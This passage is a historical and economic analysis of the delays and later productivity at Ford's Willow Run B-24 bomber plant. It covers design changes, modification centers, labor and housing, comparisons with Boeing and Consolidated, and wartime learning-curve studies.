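The Army's solution was to let the factories build a standard aircraft and have others modify it. General Brett of the Army Air Forces had visited Britain in 1941 and found British depots struggling to modify the American aircraft they received. The Army then set up modification centers at home, the first of them in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942. It wanted the manufacturers to run the centers, but they were too busy, so it turned to the airlines, which had suitable maintenance shops.

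Trainor dates Ford's agreement with the Army to the first quarter of 1943. Under it, Willow Run would build B-24s in more predictable designs, and modification centers would add the upgrades afterwards. *The Production Record* counts 28 centers during the war. The government spent $100 million on 21 of them, and at their peak they employed more than 45,000 people. The center at Birmingham, Alabama, worked mainly on B-24s from Willow Run before the B-29 took up most of its capacity.

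Workers at modification centers had to reach into finished aircraft, often outdoors with a tarpaulin over the cockpit. An installation that took minutes on an assembly line could take them hundreds of hours. One center spent 8,000 hours of labor on an aircraft that had taken 9,000 hours to build.

That case was probably exceptional. Some estimates put the centers' share of all the labor that went into wartime military aircraft at 25 to 50 percent, but even the low end seems too high. Airframe plants employed about 939,000 people in 1943, roughly 20 times as many as the centers had at their peak. *The Production Record* says that modifying a plane took from a dozen hours to many hundreds, and that heavy bombers needed the most. Seven hundred hours would be about 5 percent of the 14,500 that Consolidated's San Diego plant needed for a B-24 in January 1944. The Army's repair depots and overseas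 bases also modified aircraft, so the true share was higher than 5 percent.

Critics say that modification centers only moved the work elsewhere. Jalopnik's *How Detroit's Aircraft Production Dream Crashed And Burned* notes that many aircraft left Willow Run straight for other factories to be updated. This weakens any claim about how fast Ford built bombers. For most of the war, the government could accept an aircraft and then send it for modification, so official acceptance counts include planes that were not yet ready for combat. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission adds that manufacturers often froze a design to speed production and completed aircraft with known flaws that had to be fixed before use.

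The official historians accept that mass production imposed a heavy burden of modification, but argue that the Army could not have reduced it much before 1944 without unacceptable delays in production. They were writing the Army's own history, but the Army's later conduct supports them. By the end of August 1944, when output was high enough to risk some delay, the Army had agreed with the makers of the B-24 and four other aircraft that they would make the changes during production and that it would accept only completed planes. If the modification centers had been merely wasteful, the Army could have made that agreement earlier. The centers used a great deal of extra labor so that the lines could keep running while bombers were scarce.

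### Ford's case and its critics

Ford blamed the government for repeatedly changing the design of the bomber it had contracted Ford to mass-produce. Ford's production method depended on a fixed design, and Trainor reports that Sorensen told the Army it could not work without one. According to the Northern Advocate, members of the Truman Committee partly accepted this explanation in February 1943, but The Henry Ford reports that Truman was unimpressed and wanted finished bombers. However, Sherman and Shackman quote a May 1943 magazine report in which the committee said Willow Run's actual production work compared favorably with that of any other airplane plant.

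The critics argue that frequent changes were normal in building military aircraft and that Ford should have planned for them. James "Dutch" Kindelberger, president of North American Aviation, said, "You can't expect a blacksmith to make a watch overnight." A 1943 congressional report criticized Ford for copying a car assembly line too closely despite warnings from experienced aircraft builders. The Future of Things' *Detroit's Dream of Aircraft Production* describes the whole car industry as far less flexible than aircraft manufacturing and unable to absorb frequent design changes.

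Production of Boeing's B-17, the other main American heavy bomber, was less rigid, and its design was never frozen. General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020) describes how suppliers shipped some of its parts undrilled, such as the panels that smooth the joint between wing and fuselage, so that workers could fit them by hand. Fitting a few awkward joints by hand is slower, but it leaves fewer tools to replace when the design changes.

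The time Willow Run lost to design changes depended on how many the government required and how long each one took. Ford largely determined how long they took by choosing steel dies, thousands of fixtures and a closely timed line. It made those choices in 1941, when Sorensen already knew that no two of Consolidated's bombers were alike.

The timing also weakens Ford's claim that design changes caused the early delay. Changes could not interrupt the assembly line until it was running, and the first B-24 came off it in September 1942. Earlier changes may have forced Ford to redo some drawings and dies, but most of the preceding 17 months of work would have been necessary even if the design had never changed. Ford's complaint is stronger for 1943, when the tools and assembly line were in place but the plant was building a model that the Army no longer wanted to send into combat.

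The critics' argument is weaker for 1944. Ford built 3,991 complete bombers that year with the steel dies and fixtures the critics had objected to, and *The Production Record* calls Willow Run the prime example of aircraft mass production in 1944 and 1945. According to the IPMS/USA review, Consolidated did not have a true assembly line at San Diego until 1944, and it used lessons from Willow Run to build one.

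## What part did labor, housing and management play in the delay?

Ford had trouble finding, housing and keeping workers, and the senators who came to Willow Run in February 1943 blamed a labor shortage as well as design changes for the delay. But the plant reached its best output in 1944 with fewer employees than it had in mid-1943, so headcount alone cannot explain the slow ramp.

### A factory in farm country

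Fewer than 500 people lived around the site, according to Motley Moose's *Tuesday in Mooseville, Extra Edition* (2019), a blog post on the plant's history. Ford expected most workers to come from Detroit. *Overcoming Fear*, Majerczyk's article on labor relations at the plant, puts the trip at 27 miles, and other accounts range from 25 to 35. The drive took nearly an hour each way.

The plan depended on private cars, which the war soon made hard to keep on the road. Motley Moose dates tire rationing to 5 January 1942 and the end of civilian car production to 9 February. Gasoline rationing did not reach Michigan until December, so for most of 1942 workers worried more about tires than fuel. Wilson (1956), in *The Story of Willow Run*, a history written for the local school board, describes employees who drove in from 60 or 70 miles away, so Majerczyk's claim that the rationing laws forbade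 the commute seems too strong. Roads also came late. Officials dedicated the plant's access roads two days after the first B-24 left the line, and the expressway to Detroit opened in March 1945, less than four months before production ended.

Sorensen's hotel-room plan called for 100,000 workers, and Ford later cut the estimate to 60,000. Employment peaked at 42,506 in June 1943, according to *Chronology*, and had fallen to 28,411 a year later. The gap between plan and peak overstates the labor shortage, because Ford came close to building a bomber an hour without ever employing more than 42,506 people there. The original estimate was too high, at least for a plant that by 1944 was getting many of its parts from elsewhere.

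### Where the workers slept

Sherman and Shackman report that by early 1942 there were no rooms to rent within 15 miles of the plant. Landlords rented one bed to two or three people who worked different shifts. Other workers lived in trailers, tents, converted gas stations and shacks they built from scrap. In late August 1942, two weeks before the first B-24 left the line, the state police evicted workers camping in crowded, unsanitary conditions near the plant.

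The United Auto Workers, the union that represented Ford's employees, proposed a planned town for them in 1941. In May 1942 the National Housing Agency announced Bomber City, a permanent community of 6,000 homes. Some residents doubted that the area had enough water or could dispose of the sewage, and others objected to spending scarce materials on houses. Majerczyk adds that conservatives in Superior Township feared a voting bloc of 40,000 union members. Henry Ford also resisted until the federal government pressed him. In August the War Production Board, which rationed materials, cut the project to 2,500 homes, and in October the government made the housing temporary at the union's request.

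Construction itself was quick. Photographs in Wilson show work just beginning at the site in October 1942, and the first dormitory opened in February 1943. Willow Lodge had room for 3,000 people, about 8 percent of the plant's employees that month. Trailers for couples followed in March. The first family apartments were ready in June according to Wilson, or in August according to *Chronology*. By the end of 1943 the government had built shelter for more than 15,000 people, but employment had peaked in June, about when the first families could move in. Willow Village, the family project, was planned for 2,500 families but never housed more than 1,728 during the war.

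The sociologist Lowell Carr and a colleague, James Stermer, studied the community as it formed. Their project began in 1942 with questions about how the plant and the war were changing family life, according to *36 Willow Run published*, a 2010 post on a Stermer family blog. Carr and Stermer (1952) published the results as *Willow Run: A Study of Industrialization and Cultural Inadequacy*. By "cultural inadequacy" they meant that people often meet a new situation without the habits or institutions to deal with it. Housing was their clearest case. Industry had no accepted rule for when a manufacturer should pay for homes and services around a new plant. Sorensen had estimated floor space and labor for every unit of the bomber, but nobody was responsible for planning the workers' housing. Ford and the government could each reasonably think that housing was the other's problem, and a year went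 by before building began.

### Hiring to stand still

In one month Ford hired 2,900 people at Willow Run and lost 3,100. A plant's workforce follows simple bookkeeping:

employees next month = employees this month + people hired − people who left

After a month of interviews, fingerprinting and orientation lectures, Ford had 200 fewer workers than before.

Edsel Ford told the senators that more than 10,000 employees had left since the summer of 1942, 5,000 of them for the armed forces, according to the Northern Advocate. Over roughly the same eight months, employment rose from 22,435 to 37,133, according to the *Chronology*. To gain 14,700 workers while losing 10,000, the company must have hired about 24,700, or 1.7 for every one it added. The Northern Advocate puts February's employment at only 30,000, which would make the ratio 2.3. Aircraft makers as a whole hired 2.1 workers for each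 one they added in 1942, so turnover at Willow Run over those eight months was probably ordinary for the industry. In the month with 3,100 departures, the plant lost at least 7 percent of its workforce, compared with an average of about 4 percent a month in the period Edsel Ford described.

New workers are also slow at first and need instruction. In a hypothetical plant with 40,000 employees, each newcomer works at half speed for three months before becoming proficient, and each instructor teaches ten newcomers.

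| | 4 percent leave each month | 7.5 percent leave each month |
|---|---|---|
| Hires needed to stand still | 1,600 a month | 3,000 a month |
| Employees still learning | 4,800 | 9,000 |
| Instructors | 480 | 900 |
| Labor lost, in full-time workers | 2,880 | 5,400 |
| Share of the workforce | 7% | 14% |

The plant would bear this burden every month even without growing, and growth adds more beginners. If Ford hired at an even pace, as many as a quarter of the people at Willow Run in February 1943 had been there less than three months. If no one had left, the share would have been about 15 percent.

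About half of the 10,000 departed workers in Edsel Ford's figure had joined the armed forces, and better housing would not have kept them. If it had kept all the others, which is a generous assumption, the lost labor in the 4 percent column would fall from 7 percent to under 4. Turnover could still have done more damage than these averages suggest, because losing a few experienced riveters at one station slows the whole line. Bad housing also led to absenteeism, according to Majerczyk, though nobody seems to have published an absenteeism rate for Willow Run.

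### Training, and the workers Ford turned away

Ford taught new employees on site. The Henry Ford describes orientation lectures on the aircraft industry and the B-24, and classes for specialists such as riveters. According to some accounts, the school trained up to 8,000 students a week. That figure must include short courses or repeat attendance, since Ford was hiring only about 3,000 people a month. Pay was a strong attraction. One Ann Arbor woman said she went from earning 35 cents an hour at a dairy store to $1.10 at the plant, where she worked nine-hour days and a full Saturday. The government's dormitories paid less and struggled to find maids and janitors. Clara Van Winkle, who recruited for them, told Wilson that she had hired people who could not get used to the plant's noise.

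Henry Ford had objected to employing women, and none worked at Willow Run in January 1942. By May they made up 15 percent of the workforce and earned the same wages as men in the same jobs, according to Quigley's magazine history, which relies on a talk by Randy Hotton, a former director of the nearby Yankee Air Museum. That would be about 3,000 women, the number a union official gave in August. Majerczyk also cites 11,000 for May, which is hard to believe because the plant had only 22,435 employees in June. At the peak the plant employed more than 15,000 women, or 35 percent of the staff. On these numbers, women supplied about 12,000 of the 20,000 workers added between June 1942 and June 1943. Without them, the plant would hardly have grown after losing workers to the draft.

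Ford had long hired more Black workers than other car companies did, but it was much slower to employ them at Willow Run. In the late 1920s they made up a tenth of its workforce. In early 1942 the UAW asked that Black women make up 7 percent of the women hired for the bomber plant. Harry Bennett, who ran Ford's security force and much of its hiring, rejected the request when a union-backed committee met him in May. By late August the plant still had no Black women, and its only Black men were 425 whom Ford had transferred from its Rouge complex. Meanwhile, Bennett sent recruiters to the South with bus passes.

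Officials segregated the housing too. Black employees had a separate project of 80 homes, Parkridge. Willow Village did not accept its first Black tenants until July 1944, seven months after its wartime population had peaked well below capacity. Nobody knows how many workers Ford lost this way, but Ford and the housing authorities partly caused these shortages themselves, while the company was telling senators it could not find enough people.

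### Fear and the union

Bennett's Service Department employed former convicts and informers, and its men had beaten union organizers outside the Rouge complex in 1937. Majerczyk argues that workers had to overcome this culture of fear before Willow Run could produce. Ford signed its first contract with the UAW in 1941, the year construction started. The contract gave workers a grievance procedure and seniority rights, so a foreman could no longer decide alone whom to rehire after a layoff. It also required Bennett's men to wear identifying clothing. These terms probably made it easier to keep people, but there are no turnover figures from before and after the contract to test that.

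Labor relations were still bad in September 1943, when the leaders of a union representing 35,000 workers at the plant wrote to President Roosevelt asking for an investigation. They called Willow Run "one of the outstanding failures of this war", according to *Investigation Urged* (1943), a report in New Zealand's Dominion newspaper. They complained that Ford's labor policy had held back production, that the company could never recruit enough workers, and that it was putting up another large building it had no prospect of staffing. They also claimed that Ford sent planes elsewhere for assembly because its own final assembly could not keep up. That claim was at least partly wrong, since the government had planned from the start for some planes to be shipped as kits. Their complaint about recruiting is more persuasive, because employment had passed its peak that summer while output was still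 far below target.

### Pressure from Washington and a new manager

Senator Truman first visited the plant in April 1942. On 16 February 1943 he announced an inquiry into Willow Run and a new Curtiss-Wright factory because there was "virtually no production at either plant", the Evening Post's *Plane Production at New U.S. Plants* (1943) reported. The Office of War Information, the government's news agency, said at the same time that Willow Run might reach its peak within a year, but it took about 14 months. Truman inspected the plant the week of his announcement with two other senators, including Mon Wallgren, who chaired the aviation subcommittee, according to a caption in the Ann Arbor News' *The War Production Investigating Committee visits Willow Run Bomber Plant* (1943). Committee members afterwards reported vast improvement over the previous year.

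Hotton's account of the inquiry, as Quigley relates it, is kinder to Ford. In it, the committee cleared the company, blamed Consolidated for meddling, and called for a single plant manager with authority over daily operations, after which production picked up. Hotton also says that the government was considering nationalizing the whole Ford Motor Company. The Materiel Command's proposal that September, which is better documented, concerned only the factory. Hotton was a museum director raising money to save the building, so he had reason to favor Ford, and his claim that the committee cleared the company is hard to reconcile with the 1943 congressional report that faulted Ford's assembly line.

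Ford's leadership changed in 1943. Edsel Ford died on 26 May, and by the autumn Mead Bricker had replaced Sorensen as head of Willow Run. Early in 1944 Sorensen lost a power struggle and left the company.

Sorensen had designed Willow Run to turn raw metal into finished bombers, but on 5 April 1943 Ford agreed to move some B-24 work to its other plants and to subcontractors and to use Willow Run mainly for final assembly. Much of the work went to places where workers already had homes, so fewer people had to commute to the plant in Ypsilanti Township. By June 1944 Willow Run employed a third fewer people than a year before.

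### Accounting for the recovery

The length of the delay depends on what it was reasonable to expect. According to Hotton, William Knudsen, the former General Motors president who directed the government's production effort, thought in 1940 that industry would need 18 months to tool up and another 18 to reach peak output. Willow Run took about 19 months for each. Hotton was speaking in 2015 and may have rounded the forecast toward the outcome, but if his figures are roughly right, labor and management troubles put Ford months behind Knudsen's schedule and much further behind Edsel Ford's promises.

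Labor, housing and management could not have done much to delay the first aircraft. In June 1942 the plant already had more than 22,000 workers, but its assembly line had not yet finished a bomber because the tools were not ready.

Monthly output grew fastest between January 1943 and April, from 31 or 37 aircraft (sources differ) to 146. This was also too early for most of the remedies to explain it. Bricker was not yet in charge, no family housing had opened, and Ford did not agree to move work out until April. The first dormitory and the first trailers had only just opened. Employment rose by 14 percent between February and June, while monthly output, counting kits, rose from 70 to 190. More likely, output grew because Ford's tools had begun to work properly and the thousands of people it hired in 1942 had learned their jobs.

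The later remedies overlapped in time. Ford finished about 125 complete bombers a month from July to October 1943, about 160 a month at the end of the year, and more than 400 in its best month the next spring. Housing can explain only a small part of this increase. It may have steadied attendance, but employment was falling as the apartments filled.

Moving work out of the plant probably mattered more. Willow Run made about 4.5 aircraft per 1,000 employees in June 1943 and at least 10.7 in its peak month, when it made 453 with no more than about 42,300 people. For this alone to explain the rise, it would have had to remove more than half of the plant's labor on each aircraft. If it removed 30 percent, roughly the share of airframe weight that subcontractors supplied across the industry, output per employee would have risen by about 43 percent, but it actually rose by at least about 140 percent.

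Bricker's arrival coincided with the final climb in production, but by then the B-24H line had been running for months and the outside suppliers had had half a year to get started. A firmer manager may have made those changes work. The monthly figures cannot separate Bricker's contribution from the effects of a settled design and a workforce that had stopped growing and had time to learn.

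## Was Ford slower than the aircraft companies?

Every maker of heavy bombers had to hire beginners, make new tools and absorb design changes, so Ford's delay means little unless compared with the other companies' records. *The Production Record* concludes that Ford got into production later than most airframe manufacturers and needed more of their help than it had first sought. The dates support this for the period before the first bombers appeared. After that, Ford's output rose about as quickly as the best aircraft companies' did, though its plant was much larger.

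### From the order to the thousandth bomber

*Problems of accelerating aircraft production during World War II* (Lilley et al., 1946), a Harvard business school study, compares how quickly wartime plants built up production. A thread by the user swampyankee on an aviation history forum reproduces its figures for the months each heavy-bomber plant took to build its 5th and its 1,000th aircraft. The last column here is the difference between the two.

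| Plant | Aircraft | Months to 5th | Months to 1,000th | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, Seattle | B-17 | 14 | 27 | 13 |
| Consolidated, San Diego | B-24 | 19 | 29 | 10 |
| Douglas, Long Beach | B-17 | 14 | 31 | 17 |
| Lockheed, Burbank | B-17 | 14 | 32 | 18 |
| North American, Dallas | B-24 | 18 | 34 | 16 |
| Ford, Willow Run | B-24 | 23 | 35 | 12 |
| Consolidated, Fort Worth | B-24 | 18 | 36 | 18 |
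| Douglas, Tulsa | B-24 | 23 | 43 | 20 |

The month counts seem to start at the government's go-ahead to each company. Boeing received a letter of intent for 512 B-17Es in July 1940 and delivered the first five 14 months later, in September 1941, according to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of the Seattle plant. A post in the forum thread dates Ford's go-ahead to December 1940, two months before the letters of intent. Counting from that month puts Ford's 5th complete bomber in November 1942 and its 1,000th in November 1943, the month workers celebrated it.

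The figures for Dallas and Tulsa are less reliable. Kassel Mission counts 966 B-24s from Dallas and 964 from Tulsa, both under a thousand, so the Harvard team must have rounded up or included other aircraft.

Ford and Tulsa took the longest to build their 5th aircraft. Ford took nine months longer than the three B-17 plants and four months longer than San Diego. But only San Diego went from its 5th aircraft to its 1,000th faster than Ford did. Fort Worth and Tulsa were slow partly because they were waiting for kits from Ford.

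Ford was copying another company's aircraft, but so were Douglas and Lockheed, which built the B-17 under license and each had a 5th bomber after 14 months. They had built aircraft before, and Boeing's Seattle staff helped them. Consolidated was less able to help Ford because it was expanding its own factory and had no complete set of drawings to hand over. North American had a similar problem when it relied on Ford. According to the swampyankee thread, its engineers found Ford's B-24 drawings unacceptable and redrew them for Dallas, yet it had a 5th bomber after 18 months.

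Mishina reports that only 9 percent of Boeing's eventual main building in Seattle was finished before the war. Boeing started the next section in May 1940 and moved in six months later, then began the largest section that October. It set up a tooling department in August 1940 because the B-17E's redesign had made about three-quarters of its existing tools obsolete. The department finished most of the 70,000 dies and jigs it needed in time for mass production of the B-17E. Boeing made more tools than Ford, which designed about 30,000 dies and 11,000 fixtures, and still started sooner. Ford's tools were heavier and meant to last, and Ford had to learn the aircraft before it could design them.

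Comparing how long each company took to build a thousand bombers favors the one with the bigger plant. The government wanted 200 complete bombers a month from Willow Run, while Boeing had equipped Seattle for 75. At those rates, a thousand bombers would take Ford five months and Boeing a little over 13. Boeing went from its 5th bomber to its 1,000th in 13 months, so on average it ran at its planned rate almost from the start. Ford took 12 months, more than twice as long as its planned rate implied. Boeing passed 100 aircraft a month in July 1942 and 200 in May 1943, then delivered 362 in March 1944, nearly five times its planned rate. Ford's best month was about twice its official target.

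### The 5th to the 500th

The Harvard study also reportedly found that most aircraft took two to three years to go from the start of design to the 5th unit, then more than a year to reach the 500th. Ford had no design work to do, so only the second stage is comparable.

Willow Run passed 500 aircraft in May 1943 if kits are included. Complete bombers are the fairer count, and Ford built its 500th complete bomber in early July, about eight months after its 5th. That was faster than the reported norm.

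The norm is rough, though, because it reflects orders as well as difficulty. GregP, in *Time from 1st Aircraft to 1,000th Aircraft*, describes a chart from the study in which Boeing's first 500 B-17s took from mid-1937 to about April 1942, and the next 500 only until about September. Boeing was slow before the war because the Army bought few bombers. Some members of Congress thought the B-17 too large and too expensive, and Boeing built only 134 before the B-17E. It delivered the first five B-17Es in September 1941 and the 500th in about May 1942, when the next version appeared, which is also about eight months.

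Ford built its second 500 bombers in four months and Boeing in about five. Production rose at nearly the same pace at both companies, but Ford's rise began 14 months later. Ford got its go-ahead five months after Boeing, then took nine months longer to reach its fifth bomber.

Ford looks worse if only combat-ready aircraft count. The swampyankee thread dates Consolidated's first fully combat-capable B-24s to January 1942, 18 months after its go-ahead. Ford's first came with the B-24H in mid-1943, about 31 months after Ford's go-ahead. One poster concludes that Ford wasted a full year and that its first 800 bombers were "useless for combat". That description of the aircraft is fair, but many of them were used to train crews, which would otherwise have required bombers the Army could send to the front.

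The Harvard study, as quoted in the same thread, also totals the airframe weight each plant produced through the end of 1944. San Diego made 180.7 million pounds, Boeing's Seattle plant 166.4 million, Douglas's Long Beach plant 124.0 million and Willow Run 123.1 million. Willow Run's figure probably leaves out Ford's kits. Even so, Willow Run, the most famous aircraft factory of the war, was not the most productive over the period when the Army most needed bombers. According to the thread, it did not overtake San Diego and Seattle in monthly output of heavy bombers until March 1944.

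### Hours of labor per bomber

Mass production was supposed to save labor, so labor hours per aircraft are the best test of Ford's method. *The Production Record* gives the hours needed to build a complete airframe at seven plants, including subcontracted work and the installation of engines and equipment.

| Aircraft | Plant | January 1943 | January 1944 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-17 | Boeing, Seattle | 35,400 | 18,600 | 47% |
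| B-24 | Consolidated, San Diego | 24,800 | 14,500 | 42% |
| B-25 | North American, Inglewood | 14,800 | 10,700 | 28% |
| C-46 | Curtiss, Buffalo | 113,000 | 49,500 | 56% |
| C-54 | Douglas, Santa Monica | 142,100 | 62,600 | 56% |
| P-38 | Lockheed, Burbank | 14,800 | 9,600 | 35% |
| P-47 | Republic, Farmingdale | 22,200 | 9,100 | 59% |

The B-17 and B-24 were similar in size, and Consolidated needed fewer hours than Boeing in both months, although Boeing had been quicker to start. The history gives no figure for Willow Run, Fort Worth, Tulsa or Dallas. A post in the swampyankee thread says Ford took until January 1944 to roughly equal San Diego, and that the very low figures Ford's admirers quote date only from June or July 1944.

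Ford's employment and output give a rough estimate of its labor per aircraft. If everyone at the plant worked nine hours a day for 26 days a month, each aircraft, counting kits as aircraft, took about 52,000 hours in June 1943 and between 14,700 and 21,900 in April 1944, depending on how far employment had fallen by then. These estimates include clerks, guards and trainees, whom the official table may leave out, but exclude the work Ford had moved to other plants. Ford appears to have used far more labor per aircraft than the San Diego plant in mid-1943 and about as much in the spring of 1944.

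If Ford did match San Diego's labor hours per bomber in January 1944, its tools had helped. Ford had delivered about 1,315 complete bombers by then. San Diego had built more than 1,100 by January 1943, when it was still using 24,800 hours on each. At a similar point in cumulative output, Ford was therefore using about 40 percent less labor per bomber. Part of that advantage came from starting later, when Ford could draw on Consolidated's experience. Ford's workers also got practice from building kits, which the count of complete bombers leaves out.

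Labor was only part of the cost. Sinclair (2021), in *WWII Weapons cost, mostly aircraft*, a compilation of archive figures, reports that Ford's heavier tooling saved labor but that its bombers cost about the same as others, partly because of frequent design changes. The San Diego plant was hard to beat, since its cost per aircraft fell 59 percent, from $304,391 in 1942 to $124,516 in 1944, according to History of War.

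### Where Boeing's savings came from

Aircraft plants that used less hardware than Ford also sharply reduced their labor per plane. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 142,837 hours of direct labor for each of the five bombers it delivered in September 1941, but only 15,316 hours per bomber by August 1944. A conventional learning curve fitted to these data gives a learning rate of 28 percent. Mishina investigated the source of this learning.

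Larger factories, a simpler design and earlier experience do not explain why Boeing's labor hours per plane fell. Larger factories can divide work more finely, but Boeing had 69 percent of its wartime buildings and equipment by the end of 1941 and 96 percent a year later, while hours kept falling until August 1944. The bomber did not become simpler to build either. Boeing made 1,549 engineering changes to the B-17E and its two successors, mostly in response to requests from the battlefield, and they generally added guns and equipment. Boeing had not gained the knowledge from earlier work, since most of the roughly 2,100 aircraft it built in its first quarter-century were smaller than the B-17 and not made of metal.

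Mishina's most surprising evidence concerns practice on the shop floor, the usual explanation for a learning curve. The skilled men who had built the early B-17s joined the armed forces or became supervisors, and Boeing lowered its hiring standards to replace them. It employed fewer than 1,000 women in 1941 and 16,000 by early 1944. When Boeing set its records for output and efficiency, most of its workers had held a factory job for only a year or two. Individual workers learned, but they left too quickly for their experience to build up in the plant.

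Mishina concludes that Boeing had improved its production system, the procedures that moved parts and people through the plant. The average bomber spent 1.48 months in the plant in late 1942, 0.88 months in 1943 and 0.48 months in 1944. When a plant is full of part-built aircraft, halving the time each one spends there lets the plant deliver twice as many per month.

Several changes shortened the time an aircraft spent in production. Assembly took about 80 percent of direct labor, much of it spent correcting parts that did not fit. Once, when a machine broke down, a worker finished the job with a hand tool to keep to schedule, which caused fitting problems further along the line. Boeing introduced templates, clearer drawings and stricter procedures to prevent such errors. It also divided the aircraft into ever smaller sections so that more people could work on one bomber without getting in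 each other's way. Executives at several heavy-bomber makers found that handling took up more than 70 percent of an aircraft's time in production, and that some parts traveled over a mile between stations fifty feet apart. They cut stocks of parts to eight to ten days' supply and arranged for parts to move in a direct line.

This kind of production requires a lot of planning. Boeing's production planning and control staff grew from 200 in January 1939 to 2,960 in January 1945, some of whom worked on the B-29. The purchasing staff who tracked outside suppliers grew from six to 130. If Mishina is right, these staff did most of the learning, and direct labor fell because workers spent less time waiting, carrying and reworking.

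Mishina also tested this statistically with 40 months of data, measuring experience by time elapsed, total output so far, and the highest monthly output so far. The last measure fitted best. Each doubling of the plant's record monthly output was associated with about 31 percent fewer hours per bomber, after allowing for current output and capital per worker. On this view, a plant learns by attempting rates it has never reached before and learns little by repeating old ones.

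The statistical evidence is weaker than the historical evidence. While output was growing, record output and current output were almost the same, so their effects can be distinguished only in 1944, after Boeing began cutting B-17 production. Hours per bomber then rose to 21,357 by December. Total output to date can only increase, so it cannot explain the rise. But Boeing was converting the plant to the B-29 at the same time, and Mishina acknowledges that the disruption might have hidden continued learning.

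### Learning under pressure

Older studies of the aircraft industry found that plants that had built more planes needed less labor per plane, and attributed this to experience. But the government gave orders to plants it expected to deliver. Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2023) shows that plants with more accumulated output had already been more productive a year earlier, so some of the learning curve reflects productive plants getting more orders.

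The data come from monthly reports that every aircraft maker had to send to the Army Air Forces. They cover 61 plants and 83 models, and give the hours of labor in the last aircraft each plant delivered that month, along with the plant's floor space and shifts. To find changes in demand unrelated to a plant's own performance, Ilzetzki used the national output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants. When commanders wanted more bombers and fewer fighters for strategic reasons, every bomber plant tended to receive more orders, whether or not it was doing well.

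On average, each extra 1 percent of demand raised output per hour of labor by about a third of a percent within a year. If that held for large changes, a plant whose orders doubled would get about a quarter more aircraft from each hour of work. The gains were concentrated in plants short of capacity. Those using their buildings or workers most intensively at the start of the war had productivity growth 60 to 100 percent higher in the year after a given rise in demand. The explanation is that a full plant has no idle space to fill when a new order arrives, so it has to find a better method.

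The busier plants did this in several ways. They moved about 10 percent of their production hours to feeder plants within six months of a rise in demand, and their absenteeism rose less than at other plants. They also seem to have been more likely to adopt assembly lines, though Ilzetzki calls that evidence only suggestive. Ilzetzki (2024) reached the same conclusions in the version published in the *American Economic Review*.

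Ilzetzki's appendix describes plants that resemble Willow Run more closely than Boeing's. North American's new B-25 factory in Kansas City nearly tripled its labor productivity between early 1943 and mid-1945, after a new manager divided the aircraft into subassemblies. Absenteeism there fell from 8.2 percent to 3.2 percent as the company offered prizes for attendance and gave workers more time off. Bell's B-29 plant at Marietta, Georgia, raised labor productivity sevenfold from early 1944 to the end of the war. Bell built hundreds of houses beside the plant, ran buses from as far as 60 miles away and provided day care, steps that Ford and the government had been slow to take in Michigan. Both plants made many improvements at once, so these cases cannot show how much each one contributed.

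Ilzetzki's method would mislead if rising national demand raised a plant's productivity other than through the plant's own orders. Companies might have learned from each other, for example, as Consolidated did from Willow Run. The appendix therefore adds controls for productivity growth at other plants making the same type of aircraft. It also compares busy and less busy plants while allowing for their age, but in that comparison the national figures predict individual plants' orders only weakly, with an F-statistic of 3 where economists usually want at least 10. The average effect of demand is therefore better established than the difference between busy and less busy plants.

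Willow Run in 1943 looks like one of the plants under pressure. Two equal nine-hour shifts, six days a week, would have used its building for 64 percent of the hours in a week, while the median airframe plant peaked at 52 percent. Ford also moved work elsewhere that year, as the busier plants did. Neither study can explain the delay before Ford's first bomber, because a plant enters Ilzetzki's data when it delivers aircraft, and Mishina's series starts with Boeing's first five B-17Es. Pressure may have encouraged better methods once there was a line to improve, but in 1941 and 1942 Ford still had to wait for toolmakers to make its dies, however urgent its orders were.

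### Whether Ford's tools paid off

Mishina contrasts Boeing's "software-centered" approach with Willow Run's "hardware-centered" one. Ford tried to put the knowledge of how to build a bomber into its tools before production began, so that inexperienced people could build one with little further thought. Mishina concludes that Willow Run was highly efficient once running but took unexpectedly long to get there, and that such a plant stops improving when it reaches the output its tools allow.

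Willow Run had the highest wartime spending of the five B-24 plants. Sinclair lists $94.9 million there, $58.7 million at Fort Worth, $39.8 million at San Diego, $35.7 million at Dallas and $33.1 million at Tulsa. Boeing added $17.4 million of plant and equipment at Seattle, by Mishina's account. Not all of Ford's money went into useful tools. According to a history of wartime aircraft buying quoted in the swampyankee thread, Ford made 29,000 dies, used no more than 15,000 and had to rework about 2,400.

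If a kit counts as four-fifths of a bomber, the spending at Willow Run comes to about $11,400 for each aircraft it made, compared with about $5,300 for each of the 7,500 B-24s that Kassel Mission credits to San Diego. At $1.10 an hour, the wage one Willow Run worker remembered, Ford's tools had to save roughly 5,500 hours of labor per bomber to recover the difference. San Diego was using 14,500 hours per bomber in January 1944, so Ford would have had to average about 9,000 over its whole run. It may have come near that in the summer of 1944, but it had used several times as many hours a year earlier. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Ford, because San Diego's total leaves out buildings it already had, while Ford's includes a large building that was still useful after the war.

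The Army's decisions late in the war are better evidence for the value of Ford's tools. By 1945 the Army had cut the five B-24 lines to two, San Diego and Willow Run, and General Aviation News attributes this to how proficient Ford had become. But the Army may also have kept ordering B-24s from Willow Run because it was the factory least able to build anything else. Sinclair lists other aircraft at the plants that stopped building B-24s: the B-32 bomber at Fort Worth, the A-26 at Tulsa and the P-51 fighter at Dallas. Willow Run's entry shows only the B-24 and its subassemblies.

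Boeing's more flexible Seattle plant did not adapt to the B-29 quickly either. Boeing began converting it in April 1944, a month after its record output of B-17s, and the war ended before the plant had mass-produced the new bomber. The B-29s came from Boeing's factories at Renton and Wichita and from other companies. Boeing's flexibility helped more earlier, when it let the company deliver bombers in 1941 and make hundreds of design changes while output rose.

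Ford's tools saved the most labor after the Army's need for B-24s had begun to fall. The swampyankee thread reports that more than 900 B-24s were in storage awaiting modification on 1 January 1945, and that over 400 were still waiting when the war ended. It also reports that about 2,500 went straight from factories to desert storage and then to scrap. Ford delivered 1,486 bombers in 1945, so a good many of them probably never saw service.

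## How fast did the Liberty ship yards speed up, and how much of it was learning?

Ford complained that the Army kept changing the B-24. The Liberty ship is a useful comparison because the government barely changed its design. At the four largest yards, the ships that took the least labor needed between a quarter and a third as much as the first ones. Economists long treated this as the clearest known case of learning by doing, in which producers become more efficient simply by producing more. Records from the yards have since made that explanation much harder to defend.

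### The program

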